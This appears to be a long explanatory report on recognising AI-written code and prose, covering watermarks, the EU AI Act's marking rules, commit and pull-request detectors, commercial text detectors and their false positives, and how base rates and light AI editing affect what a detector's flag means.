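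In the 200-token example, the watermark produced 28 more green tokens than chance. If a passage of code is the same length but only a quarter of its tokens involve a free choice, the surplus drops to 7 and the formula gives a z of 0.99, which unmarked text would reach about one time in six. Because z grows with the square root of the length, the code would have to be 16 times as long, or 3,200 tokens, to match the prose, and many patches are much shorter than that.

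Repetition makes this problem worse. The formula treats each token as a separate trial, but the same pair of tokens gives the same result every time it appears, so a careful tester counts each pair only once. Code is very repetitive, which leaves fewer tokens to count.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a watermark for text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, for eligible users in the European Union. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's test results at a target false positive rate of 1%. On psychology, the detection rate was about 80% for 200-token passages and about 95% for 400-token passages. The rates were "substantially lower" on mathematics, where the wording is less flexible. OpenAI also said that its watermark performed at least as well as the others it tested, including SynthID for text. Independent results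 could be worse, since OpenAI was testing its own product, but these results already show a clear weakness on mathematics, the kind of writing closest to code.

### What editing does to a watermark

Detection fell to 17% after someone changed a quarter of the words, according to the same report. The green-list method shows how this can happen. Each token's list depends on the token before it, so changing one token disrupts two checks, its own and the next one's. If an editor changes a quarter of the tokens at random, two adjacent tokens both stay unchanged only 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). The surplus of 28 green tokens then shrinks to about 16, and z falls from 3.96 to about 2.2, just below the 1% threshold. If each list depended on the four preceding tokens, all five would have to stay unchanged, which happens 24% of the time, and z would fall below 1.

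Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. Renaming variables or rewriting a function in a different style can change a large share of the code's tokens without changing what the program does. A programmer may do both just to make the code fit the project.

After editing, a positive result is still much more informative than a negative one. Suppose 40 of 100 essays come from ChatGPT with a watermark, the students change a quarter of the words, and the detector performs at the rates OpenAI reported. It would flag about 7 of the 40 and, on average, fewer than one of the 60 human-written essays. A flagged essay would have a more than 90% chance of being AI-written, but about 36% of the unflagged essays would also be AI-written, only slightly below the 40% among all the essays.

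A positive result also doesn't show what the AI did. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers who use Claude only to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could produce marked documents. Anthropic replied two days later that a light proofread may leave too few of Claude's words to detect, but confirmed that a translation is marked throughout because Claude chooses every word. So a report that a person researched and wrote in Danish is watermarked throughout if Claude translates it into English, while one that Claude researched and a person rewrote may have no watermark.

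### Who can run the test

Most reviewers cannot check for these watermarks. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the detector as a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and for selected companies that must check their own Claude output. OpenAI gives researchers and expert organisations access to its detector case by case. It says it keeps the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Neither company lists open-source maintainers as eligible.

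Even with wider access, a reviewer would need several detectors, because each recognises only its own company's watermark. A negative result from Anthropic's detector would not rule out text from Gemini or ChatGPT. Running more detectors would also produce more false alarms. Three independent tests, each with a false positive rate of 1%, would together wrongly flag about 3% of human work.

Some of Claude's output may also lack a detectable watermark. Anthropic says this can happen, for example, when the text dates from before the company began watermarking the model's output or, for several older models, when a customer changed the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers can leave out the watermark because they control the program that picks the tokens.

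### What European law requires

The spread of watermarks in 2026 owes much to the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 50, companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, noted that this grace period had ended and that companies that ignore the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

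The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, and the Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Its drafters accepted that no single technique is yet good enough for most content. Signatories therefore commit to at least two layers, a digitally signed record and an imperceptible watermark, for audio, images, video and text in a file format that can hold metadata. The watermark may survive a screenshot that strips the signed record.

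Free-form text gets only one layer of marking, because it cannot hold metadata. Signatories must watermark it when it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking harms the quality of only very short texts and that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers. The Code acknowledges that text watermarks may be less reliable than other marks, so it lets companies restrict the detector to verified experts until better methods exist. Companies may also log their system's output and compare a disputed passage with the log. This check would not depend on any mark surviving, but the Code treats it as an optional supplement.

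Under a separate duty, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must visibly label it, unless a person has reviewed the substance and somebody holds editorial responsibility. A spell-check does not count as review. Review therefore determines whether the text needs a label, which is the reverse of routing, where the label determines whether the text gets reviewed. A newspaper whose editors properly check AI-written articles can lawfully publish them without a label, so a missing label does not show that a person wrote the text.

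The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, exclude source code from the marking duty. The exclusion applies to content in a programming language that a computer is meant to interpret, compile or execute. It also covers scripts and configuration files, and can extend to comments that form an integral part of the code. The Commission reasons that the duty exists to protect people from deception, and that content not meant for people to interpret or act on has little to do with that aim. This reasoning fits code review poorly, because reviewers read code to decide whether to accept it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

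Companies may still mark code voluntarily. Anthropic applies its watermark at the model level, so it covers Claude Code's output wherever the model has a choice of wording. The guidelines don't require other companies to do the same or to add trailers to commits.

For AI agents, the guidelines distinguish output that people perceive from steps such as internal reasoning or web requests, which need no mark. They do not mention pull requests, but a long description that an agent writes for human reviewers would appear to need a mark unless it counts as part of the code. The agent's provider could then have to watermark the description but not the several thousand lines of code in the same pull request.

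## Can AI-written code be recognised without a label?

European law does not require a mark on source code, and users can switch trailers off, so reviewers will keep receiving code of unknown origin. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li et al., 2026) describes how the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. It changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and none of its commits had an agent's signature. The contributor said they had used AI tools only for autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the available evidence does not settle who was right. A detector that worked from the content alone might help in such a dispute if it were accurate enough.

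### A test on 7.8 million commits

Horikawa and colleagues collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories, each with at least one pull request from a coding agent. The commits come from three 15-month periods: before AI coding assistants, after assistants arrived, and after agents became widely available. The main test uses the last period, from June 2025 to August 2026.

The team identified commits by Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules from the commit author's account, and commits by Claude Code from its co-author trailer. These five agents made 5.9% of the commits in the main test. Claude Code made more than four fifths of those commits, so the overall results mostly describe that tool. The team counted a commit as human if it had no recognised sign of AI and did not come from a known bot.

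The team then hid the evidence behind these classifications. Its software deleted lines containing attributions, notices that a tool had generated the commit, links to a tool's website and vendors' template text. It then replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder. For the detectors that read individual words, it also removed all co-author trailers and the line "Initial plan", which often appears in Copilot's messages. The team trained each detector on some repositories and tested it on others, so it could not score well by memorising one project's habits.

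### Good rankings, unreliable flags

A detector gives each commit a score, and researchers usually summarise the scores with the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI-made commit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that scores every AI-made commit above every human one has an AUC of 1. The best AUC on the full test set was 0.859, so that detector would score the AI-made commit higher in about 86% of random pairs of one AI-made and one human commit.

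Flagging commits is harder than ranking them because it requires a threshold. The team chose the threshold on separate data, then measured precision (the share of flagged commits that came from agents) and recall (the share of agent commits that the detector flagged). The table shows the results for TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one commit and rare in the others.

| What the detector read | AUC | Precision | Recall |
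|---|---|---|---|
| Commit message and code change | 0.859 | 0.332 | 0.497 |
| Commit message only | 0.859 | 0.320 | 0.534 |
| Code change only | 0.716 | 0.146 | 0.388 |

At this base rate, about 5,900 of every 100,000 commits would be agent-made. The best detector would catch about 2,900 of these, missing half, and would wrongly flag about 5,900 human commits. Its false positive rate is only 6.3%, but human commits are so much more common that they would make up two thirds of the roughly 8,800 flagged.

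More advanced methods did not solve the problem. On a sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol reached an AUC of 0.802 when given 16 labelled examples, and TF-IDF reached 0.799. A simple classifier trained on the output of CodeBERT, an older language model for code, did better at 0.846, but its AUC fell to 0.589 when the input was only the code change.

### Why the message reveals more than the code

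Adding the code to the commit message did not improve the AUC. Agents and people differed most in how much they wrote about a change. In the typical repository, Claude Code's median message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. A detector that used only three counts (words in the message, lines changed and files changed) reached an AUC of 0.789, compared with 0.792 for the team's main detector, which used 32 measurements.

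To control for these differences, Horikawa and colleagues compared agent and human commits from the same repository, month and programming language, with messages and changes of similar size. For Claude Code, the TF-IDF detector's AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.600. When the detector read only the code, its AUC was 0.533, barely better than guessing.

Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, found the same pattern in pull requests. His detector, also called AgenTag, separated pull requests by five agents from those submitted as human work, after he had removed tool names, links, templates and trailers. He measured its performance with F1, a score that combines precision (P) and recall (R):

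F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is 1 when precision and recall are both perfect, and low when either is low. On equal numbers of agent and human pull requests, AgenTag's F1 was 0.89 using all the evidence, 0.85 using only the title and description, and 0.65 using only the code.

Syntax, existing names and often an automatic formatting check determine many of the choices in code, which leaves less room for an agent's own style, just as it leaves less room for a watermark. Ghaleb suggests that agents are also optimised to write conventional code. A commit message has few such constraints, so the tool's default style is easier to see. Ghaleb tried four ways of representing code for the related task of telling agents apart, and none worked well. His main code representations covered only the first 4,000 characters that each pull request added, and he did not train them further for the task, so a better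 method might find more in the code.

A signal that depends on the description is easy to lose. A maintainer who squashes a pull request and writes a new message deletes most of it. A developer can also use a project's instruction file to tell an agent to write short, plain messages. Ghaleb raises this possibility, but neither study measured how far detection would fall. Horikawa and colleagues found that human commit messages had grown longer since before AI assistants, which makes them look more like the agents' messages.

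### How a precision of 33% fits with an F1 of 0.89

By the same formula, the best commit detector has an F1 of about 0.40, compared with 0.89 for AgenTag. Much of this gap comes from the base rate. Agents made half of the pull requests in Ghaleb's test, but only 5.9% of the commits.

The two results are easier to compare as odds, meaning the probability that a commit is agent-made divided by the probability that it is not.

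- Before the detector runs, the odds are 0.059 / 0.941, or 0.063.
- For a flagged commit, they are 0.332 / 0.668, or 0.497.
- The flag therefore multiplies the odds by about 7.9.

A flag multiplies the odds that a commit is agent-made by 7.9, which is the recall divided by the false positive rate. Neither of those rates depends on how common agent commits are. If half of all commits were agent-made, a flag would raise the odds from 1 to 7.9, giving a precision of 7.9 / 8.9, or about 89%. Precision would be 66% at a base rate of 20% and 7% at a base rate of 1%.

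The two values of 0.89 are different measures, though. At a 50% base rate, the commit detector would still miss half of the agents' work, so its F1 would be about 0.64. It is fairer to convert AgenTag's result to a base rate of 5.9%. If AgenTag is right about 89% of agent pull requests and 89% of human ones, its flag multiplies the odds that a pull request came from an agent by 0.89 / 0.11, or 8.1. Its precision would then be about 34%. Its flags would be about as trustworthy as the commit detector's, but it would find much more of the agents' work.

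AgenTag has more text to work with, because a pull request includes a title, a description and often several commit messages. When both studies used only commit messages and balanced classes, their results were close. Horikawa and colleagues report an F1 of 0.780, averaged over agent and human commits, and cite 0.769 for AgenTag.

Some of AgenTag's success may also come from differences between the projects in its sample. For a stricter test, Ghaleb used only repositories that contained both agent and human pull requests, and tested the detector on repositories it had not seen in training. Its F1 from the title and description was 0.81 in this test. If its error rates were equal for agent and human pull requests, the multiplier would be 4.3, and precision at a 5.9% base rate would be only 21%.

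A detector's average score over all commits can hide this problem. The detector with a precision of 0.332 has an F1 of 0.919 when each group's score is weighted by its size, because human commits dominate the average and the detector classifies most of them correctly. A maintainer deciding whether to act on a flag needs the precision at the project's own base rate.

### Agent commits counted as human

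Nobody knows the true origin of every commit in these studies. Horikawa and colleagues could recognise an agent commit only if it had a signature, and earlier sections showed how often signatures are missing. They also left out OpenAI's Codex because their rules could not identify its commits, so they counted Codex commits without a recognised sign of AI as human.

Ghaleb found direct evidence of such errors. Of the 6,618 pull requests in his human group, 334 (5.0%) contained an explicit sign of AI use, such as an agent's trailer or a link to its session. Among those his detector scored above 0.9, 39.1% contained such a sign, even though he had hidden these signs from the detector. So at least some of the detector's apparent false alarms were correct.

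These errors make the measured precision too low, because the study counts a flag on an unsigned agent commit as a mistake. In the example of 100,000 commits, suppose that another 5,900 agent commits are hidden among the human ones and that the detector finds half of them too. About half of the 5,900 apparent false alarms would then be correct, and the true precision would be 66%, twice the measured figure.

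If hidden agent commits were as easy to spot as signed ones, there could be at most about 11,900 of them, because more would have produced more flags than the detector raised. At least a third of all agent commits in these repositories would then be signed. But hidden commits may be harder to spot, because someone who removes a trailer may also shorten the message. If the detector misses many of them for this reason, its true precision would stay closer to 33%, its recall on unsigned work would be well below the measured 50%, and far more agent commits could be hidden.

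Errors can also go the other way. A squashed commit may have Claude's trailer even though a person wrote most of it, and the study would count a flag on that commit as correct. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that the overall direction of the bias in their results is unknown. They also point out that finding commits whose signatures they had masked is a different task from finding AI use that nobody disclosed.

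### New agents and later months

A project that installs a detector will soon receive work from agents that were not in the detector's training data. To simulate this, Horikawa and colleagues left out one agent at a time from the training data, along with every repository in which that agent appeared.

| Agent left out | AUC from 32 measurements | AUC from TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.702 | 0.524 |
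| Copilot | 0.706 | 0.630 |

The words that distinguished the other agents were almost useless for recognising Claude Code. Measurements such as message length worked better, but at the threshold chosen for the known agents, the detector based on them flagged only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. The AUCs for Cursor, Devin and Google Jules were 0.89 or higher, although these agents had few commits in the test. Claude Code's long messages in the training data may also have raised their scores.

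Differences between the agents help explain the weak transfer. After removing trailers, Ghaleb found that the median commit message was 35 characters for Codex and 231 for Claude Code. A detector that learns to associate long messages with agents is unlikely to recognise an agent that writes short ones.

Performance also varied over time. One detector, trained on commits from June 2025 and never updated, had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025 and 0.61 in May 2026. By August 2026 it had risen to 0.78. A change in Copilot's workflow may explain the dip. The share of Copilot's messages with an "Initial plan" line fell from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April and later recovered. The team had removed that line for TF-IDF but not for this detector, which could therefore have relied on it.

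The TF-IDF detector trained on June 2025 data scored 0.733 on Claude Code commits from July 2025 but 0.631 on those from August 2026. A version trained on data up to July 2026 scored 0.801 on the same August commits. Retraining can restore much of the lost performance, but it needs recent examples of known origin. Researchers get those examples from agents' signatures, so even a detector meant to work without labels depends on some agents continuing to sign their code.

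A detector's precision can rise because the code it looks for has become more common, even if the detector is no better. The detector trained on data from June 2025 had a precision of 0.028 for Claude Code when that agent made 0.3% of the test commits, and 0.320 when it made 10.8%, but its ability to rank the commits had not improved. At the original threshold, it found at most 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any later month.

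### Detectors that read only code

Other researchers have tested detectors on code without commit messages. For *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) assembled about 2 million code samples in nine programming languages, including AI-written samples from 77 models. In one task, they trained detectors on short algorithmic programs in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages and on research and general-purpose software.

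They scored the detectors by macro F1, the average of the F1 for AI-made code and the F1 for human code, on a scale of 0 to 100. Random guessing scored 45.73. The best detector they trained scored 43.05, and six of the others scored exactly 18.02, the score a program gets by putting every sample into the smaller group. Those six probably labelled everything AI-made, since the only samples that every detector got wrong were human-written.

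The detectors' performance depended more on the type of program than on the language. Their average macro F1 was 63 on familiar types of program in familiar languages, 42 when only the language was new, and 20 when only the type of program was new. The detectors had learned features of competition programming, such as standard opening lines, that had little to do with authorship elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model with no training for the task, did better, scoring 62.31 on a 5% sample when the team asked it to reason step by step.

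Later work has improved on these results. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, trained one copy of a small code model on AI-written files and another on human-written files. Their detector compares how probable each token is under the two copies and scores a file higher when the AI-trained copy predicts its tokens better. On the same AICD Bench task, the best version reached an AUC of 0.773 without training on the benchmark's data. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it found only 15.9% of the AI-made code.

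On whole files the new detector worked well, even for models it had not seen in training. At one fixed threshold, it flagged 5.1% of the human files in the team's test and the following shares of files with AI-made code:

| What the AI did | Files flagged |
|---|---|
| Wrote the whole file (models not seen in training) | 89.6% |
| Made edits throughout a human file | 50.6% |
| Finished a file that a person had started | 26.3% |
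| Filled gaps inside a human file | 12.7% |

When a model adds code to a person's file, it tends to keep the existing names and layout. The surrounding human code also lowers the file's average score. Many commits add to existing files, so the high figure for whole files is consistent with the weak results for code changes.

Even within a file, much of the evidence of AI authorship is in the comments. Xu and colleagues detected 47.1% of files with AI-written code at a false positive rate of 1%. They detected 21.4% when they ignored the comments, and 22.9% when they scored only the comments.

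Identifying which lines are AI-written is harder still. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) presents a set of Python files that mix human and AI lines, and reports a best F1 of 0.56 for individual lines. Xu and colleagues raised this to 0.625 on the same files, but their AUC for lines was only 0.589. On files from repositories created before 2022, their detector wrongly marked 17.3% of lines as AI-written, but fewer than 1% of whole files. A reviewer could easily mistake these wrongly highlighted lines for precise evidence.

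That low false positive rate for whole files may not hold for code that people write today. Old code is useful for testing because its human origin is fairly certain, but programming habits have changed since it was written. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared human code from 2008 to 2010 with recent AI code written for set tasks. A detector could do well on such a test by recognising the age of the code or the kind of task. The choice of period also affected the results in the commit study by Horikawa's team, whose main detector had an AUC of 0.841 when the human commits came from 2023 and 2024, and 0.792 when they were current.

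Djire (2026) argues in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* that detectors stop working as new models appear. Two older detectors in his test classified almost every program as AI-made. With equal numbers of AI and human programs, that gives an accuracy of 50%, which could be mistaken for guessing. However, he used only 18 human programs, and the AI-made ones came from older tools such as ChatGPT and StarCoder. One of the failed detectors, GPT-Sniffer, was designed to recognise ChatGPT code and failed on that too. The result shows that detectors can fail on a new set of programs, but newer models are not needed to explain the failure.

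### What a score can support

A project without time to check every commit could use the scores to decide which to check first. Of the 1% of commits that Horikawa and colleagues' main detector scored highest, 31.6% were agent-made, about five times the base rate. In a project with 1,000 commits, a reviewer who checked the top ten would find about three made by agents, compared with fewer than one in a random ten. The other 56 or so agent commits would be further down the list.

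This ranking is largely by size, since three simple counts do almost as well as the full detector. A project that wants a second look at large changes with long messages can sort by those counts directly, without claiming anything about who wrote the changes or retraining a detector for each new agent.

The scores are much weaker evidence about a single contributor. Two thirds of the flagged commits in the main test counted as human, and a commit without a flag still had about a 3% chance of being agent-made, down from 5.9%. Horikawa and colleagues therefore advise maintainers to require disclosure if they need to know who wrote a commit. When Ghaleb's system is used to flag pull requests that match no known agent, he considers the results good enough to send work for review but not to decide who wrote it.

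In the dispute over the media player, suppose the maintainer had thought it equally likely that an agent or a person wrote the code. A flag from a detector as good as the best one in the commit study would have multiplied the odds of an agent by 7.9, leaving about one chance in nine that a person wrote it. The real uncertainty would be greater, because the detector might not have been trained on output from the tool involved, and a careful person can also write long explanations for a large change.

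## Can AI-written text be recognised without a label?

Detectors recognise AI-written prose much more reliably than AI-written code, because a language model has many more choices of wording in prose. The best commercial detectors almost never flag text that people wrote before language models existed, and they catch nearly everything that a model writes from a plain request. They are much worse at distinguishing permitted help from prohibited ghostwriting, and people can evade them by disguising AI-written text.

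### How a detector reaches a verdict

Developers train a typical detector on large collections of human and AI text. Like the code detectors, it scores each new text and flags any that reaches a threshold. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) suggests that an organisation first decide how many false accusations it can tolerate, set each detector's threshold to stay within that limit, and then compare detectors by how much AI text they still catch.

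Some detectors can also return a "mixed" verdict. GPTZero, a commercial detector, estimates the probability that a text is human, AI-written or mixed, and reports the most likely of the three. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), GPTZero's "AI" category includes human text that an AI rewrote. Pangram, the detector used in the newspaper audit, calls an article mixed when it confidently classifies some segments as human and others as AI. A reporter could get that verdict by adding quotations to an AI draft or by pasting an AI summary into a story.

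Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had marked as human-written and half as AI-generated. The two detectors agreed on 98.4% of the articles marked human-written but only 78.4% of those marked AI-generated, and on 88.2% overall. Their categories do not match exactly, and the team thinks that different treatment of mixed text explains most of the disagreement.

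### Old human text and new AI text

Text from before language models is the best test of false positives, because any flag on it is a mistake. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of human text in every genre, and it missed at most 2% of the AI text in any combination of genre and model. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, each wrongly flagged up to about 2% of human reviews. GPTZero missed up to 7% of AI text, and Originality.ai missed up to 5%. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human text, depending on the genre.

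These figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors work, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages they used to measure the errors. Pangram's best threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels, and a user would not know these values in advance. But Pangram also did well with fixed thresholds, and it could handle passages of fewer than 50 words, which are too short for the other detectors.

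The research group Epoch AI avoided the problem by using the default verdict of each detector's June 2026 version. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 495 passages written by 99 people before ChatGPT. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Of 297 passages that three 2026 models wrote from a short, plain request, Pangram missed none, GPTZero two and Originality.ai one, counting a "mixed" verdict as a miss.

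Finding no errors in 495 passages is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%, and perhaps more, because each author supplied five passages. Even so, text detection could be much more precise than code detection. The best commit detector in the previous section had a precision of 33% when agents made 5.9% of commits. If 5.9% of texts were AI-written, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of human writing would have a precision of about 92%.

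General-purpose language models have also become good at detecting AI-written text. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, asked 15 models whether texts were written by a human or a machine, using 1,000 human texts and 1,000 from each model. Models from 2023 and early 2024 averaged 52% accuracy, mostly because they classified nearly everything as human-written. Models from 2026 averaged about 94%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 99%. However, the human texts came from a public dataset, so the newer models may have been trained on some of them.

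The 2026 models wrongly flagged 3.6% of human texts on average and missed 13.4% of texts written by models of their own generation. If 5.9% of all texts are AI-written, only about 60% of the texts flagged at those rates would be AI-written. The models' explanations for their verdicts are not good evidence either. For one AI-written text about medical malpractice, DeepSeek-V3 cited the detail and coherence as signs of a human author, while the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro cited the same qualities as signs of a machine.

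### How small errors grow in admissions essays

Isley and colleagues tested detectors on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025. Each application included at least five short essays. The deadline for the 2022 applications fell one day after the release of ChatGPT, so the team treated every flag from 2020 to 2022 as a false positive. The ranges below cover the yearly false-positive rates in that period.

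| What counts as AI | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one wrongly flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Both detectors make more errors when a "mixed" verdict counts as AI, because that verdict is weaker evidence. Errors are also more common per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submits several essays and any of them could be falsely flagged. If errors are independent and the rate per document is f, the chance of at least one false flag in n documents is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. In Pangram's worst year, f was 2.8%, so the formula gives 13% for five essays, close to the measured 11.9%. At that rate,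 a staff writer who submits 50 articles a year would have a 76% chance of at least one false flag. If f were 0.1%, the chance would be 5%. An organisation that keeps a record of flags against each person therefore needs a much stricter threshold than one that looks at each document separately.

Counting "mixed" verdicts also finds more AI use. By GPTZero's strictest definition, 56.1% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one AI-written essay, although the programme prohibited them. Adding high-confidence "mixed" verdicts raised the share to 71.5%. The same change added only 2 to 3 percentage points in earlier years, so most of the additional flags in 2025 probably reflect real AI use. Isley and colleagues could not measure how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because nobody knows which applicants used AI.

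Earlier research had found that detectors wrongly flagged non-native English speakers more often, but Isley and colleagues found no such difference for international applicants or those who took an English test. Before the main analysis, the team removed formatting marks, headers and essay questions from the files, which changed the verdict on 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to not AI. A reviewer who feeds a whole file into a detector may therefore get a flag that the author's own sentences did not cause.

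People did less well than the software. Five admissions officers each rated up to 100 of the essays on a scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". Their ratings had an AUC of 0.70 against GPTZero's classifications, and one officer gave almost every essay the same rating.

### Light editing and full generation

Many people use AI to polish their own drafts, and many institutions allow it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested how detectors treat such work. The team took 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–2015 and half from 2023–2025. Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each: one refined from the abstract alone, one refined with the full article as context, and one newly written from the article. The team scored the originals and the new versions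 with Pangram and GPTZero at a threshold of 0.5.

| | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Originals, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Lightly edited by AI, 2013–2015 | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Lightly edited by AI, 2023–2025 | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Newly written by AI, 2023–2025 | 97.3% | 85.1% |

"Lightly edited" here means that Gemini refined the abstract alone. Its instructions were to improve the prose and make at least some changes, not just correct grammar. Karr and colleagues did not check how much Gemini changed, so proofreading alone might produce fewer flags. Moving the threshold does not solve the problem, since raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 only reduced the share of lightly edited recent abstracts that Pangram flagged from 85% to 80%.

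Some of the flags on recent originals may be correct, because their authors could have used AI before publication and nobody knows which of them did. The results on abstracts from 2013–2015 suggest that AI use probably explains many of these flags. Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts and 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts, but none of the 74 older theology abstracts, which suggests that it does not mistake theologians' ordinary style for AI. Either theologians now use AI more than chemists do, or their own style has come to resemble AI writing. People who read a lot of AI text may pick up its habits, and a test on old writing cannot measure how often Pangram wrongly flags their work.

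In another experiment, *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) recorded whether a person or AI wrote each word. They had 99 people write in an editor that logged every keystroke, request to an AI model and accepted suggestion. They then removed texts with long passages pasted from elsewhere, which left 362. On average, AI wrote about half of the words in a text, and the text switched between human and AI writing 23 times.

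Dycke and colleagues used these logs to score the same detectors against different rules. Under one rule, a document counted as AI-written if AI supplied at least half of it. Pangram's F1 was 0.93 and GPTZero's was 0.91. Another rule, which resembles many university policies, allowed AI sentences only when the writer had asked for nothing beyond language polishing. When scored sentence by sentence under this rule, both detectors had an F1 of about 0.25 and flagged more than half of the acceptable sentences. A different detector that flagged sentences almost indiscriminately, including nearly every acceptable one, did better, with an F1 of 0.57.

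The texts were the same in both tests. The second rule depends on what the writer asked for, which is in the log but not in the finished sentence, so better training may help only to a limited extent. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) showed in *EditLens* that a model can be trained to estimate how heavily an AI edited a text. Several of them work for Pangram, which now sorts text into four levels from fully human to fully AI-generated. The Decoder reported that Pangram concedes the boundaries are "more of an art than a science". In the free version, lightly assisted text appears as human and moderately assisted text as AI-generated, so two similar uses of AI can get opposite verdicts. Even an accurate estimate of the amount of editing would not show whether the ideas were the author's own.

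### Whom the flags fall on

Karr and colleagues also found that each detector flagged fewer than 4% of AI-produced abstracts after they were deliberately rewritten to avoid detection. But in 2025, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram largely withstood deliberate rewriting, though GPTZero and Originality.ai did not. When Epoch AI tried a milder form of concealment, the three detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the passages. Detection and evasion methods both keep improving, so these figures are unlikely to hold for long.

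Suppose an institution allows AI polishing but bans AI-written work, and Pangram performs at the rates Karr and colleagues measured. Of 100 submissions, 50 involve no AI, 30 are human drafts polished with AI, and 20 are AI-written. Half of the AI-written ones are concealed.

| | Submissions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 0 |
| Human draft, AI polishing | 30 | 24 |
| AI-written, not concealed | 10 | 10 |
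| AI-written, concealed | 10 | 0 |

All 34 flagged submissions involve AI, so the detector has a precision of 100% as a test of whether AI shaped the wording. Its precision as a test of rule-breaking is 29%, and it finds only the half of the offenders who did not try to hide their AI use. A person who followed the rules and used AI to tidy a draft is far more likely to be flagged than one who broke the rules and hid it.

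The example is simplified. Its rates come from published abstracts rather than student essays, one model did all the rewriting, and it may overstate how many people conceal their use of AI. Karr and colleagues also did not study whether anyone was punished. But the imbalance appears whenever permitted polishing is common and some people work hard to hide their use of AI. It matters less if a flag only leads to a conversation about how the author worked. Karr and colleagues recommend using a score, if at all, alongside drafts, revision histories, disclosures and the author's own explanation.

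### Asking a model whether it wrote a text

A reviewer without a detector might ask a chatbot whether it wrote a passage. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, put that question to ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model judged 1,000 passages of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words, and had written a tenth of each set. A model that always answered "no" would have been right 90% of the time, and none of the ten did better. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short passages and 72.3% on the long ones, although longer passages should have been easier to judge.

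Most models denied writing nearly all the passages, including their own. In its reasoning, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" on the grounds that it should not claim authorship unless it was certain. GLM-4.5 made the opposite mistake, claiming almost half of the passages. When Bai and colleagues gave the models a list of all ten candidates and asked which had written each passage, their answers were correct about 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For the long passages, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, though those families had written only 40% of them. Some models' reasoning associated good writing with OpenAI and Anthropic.

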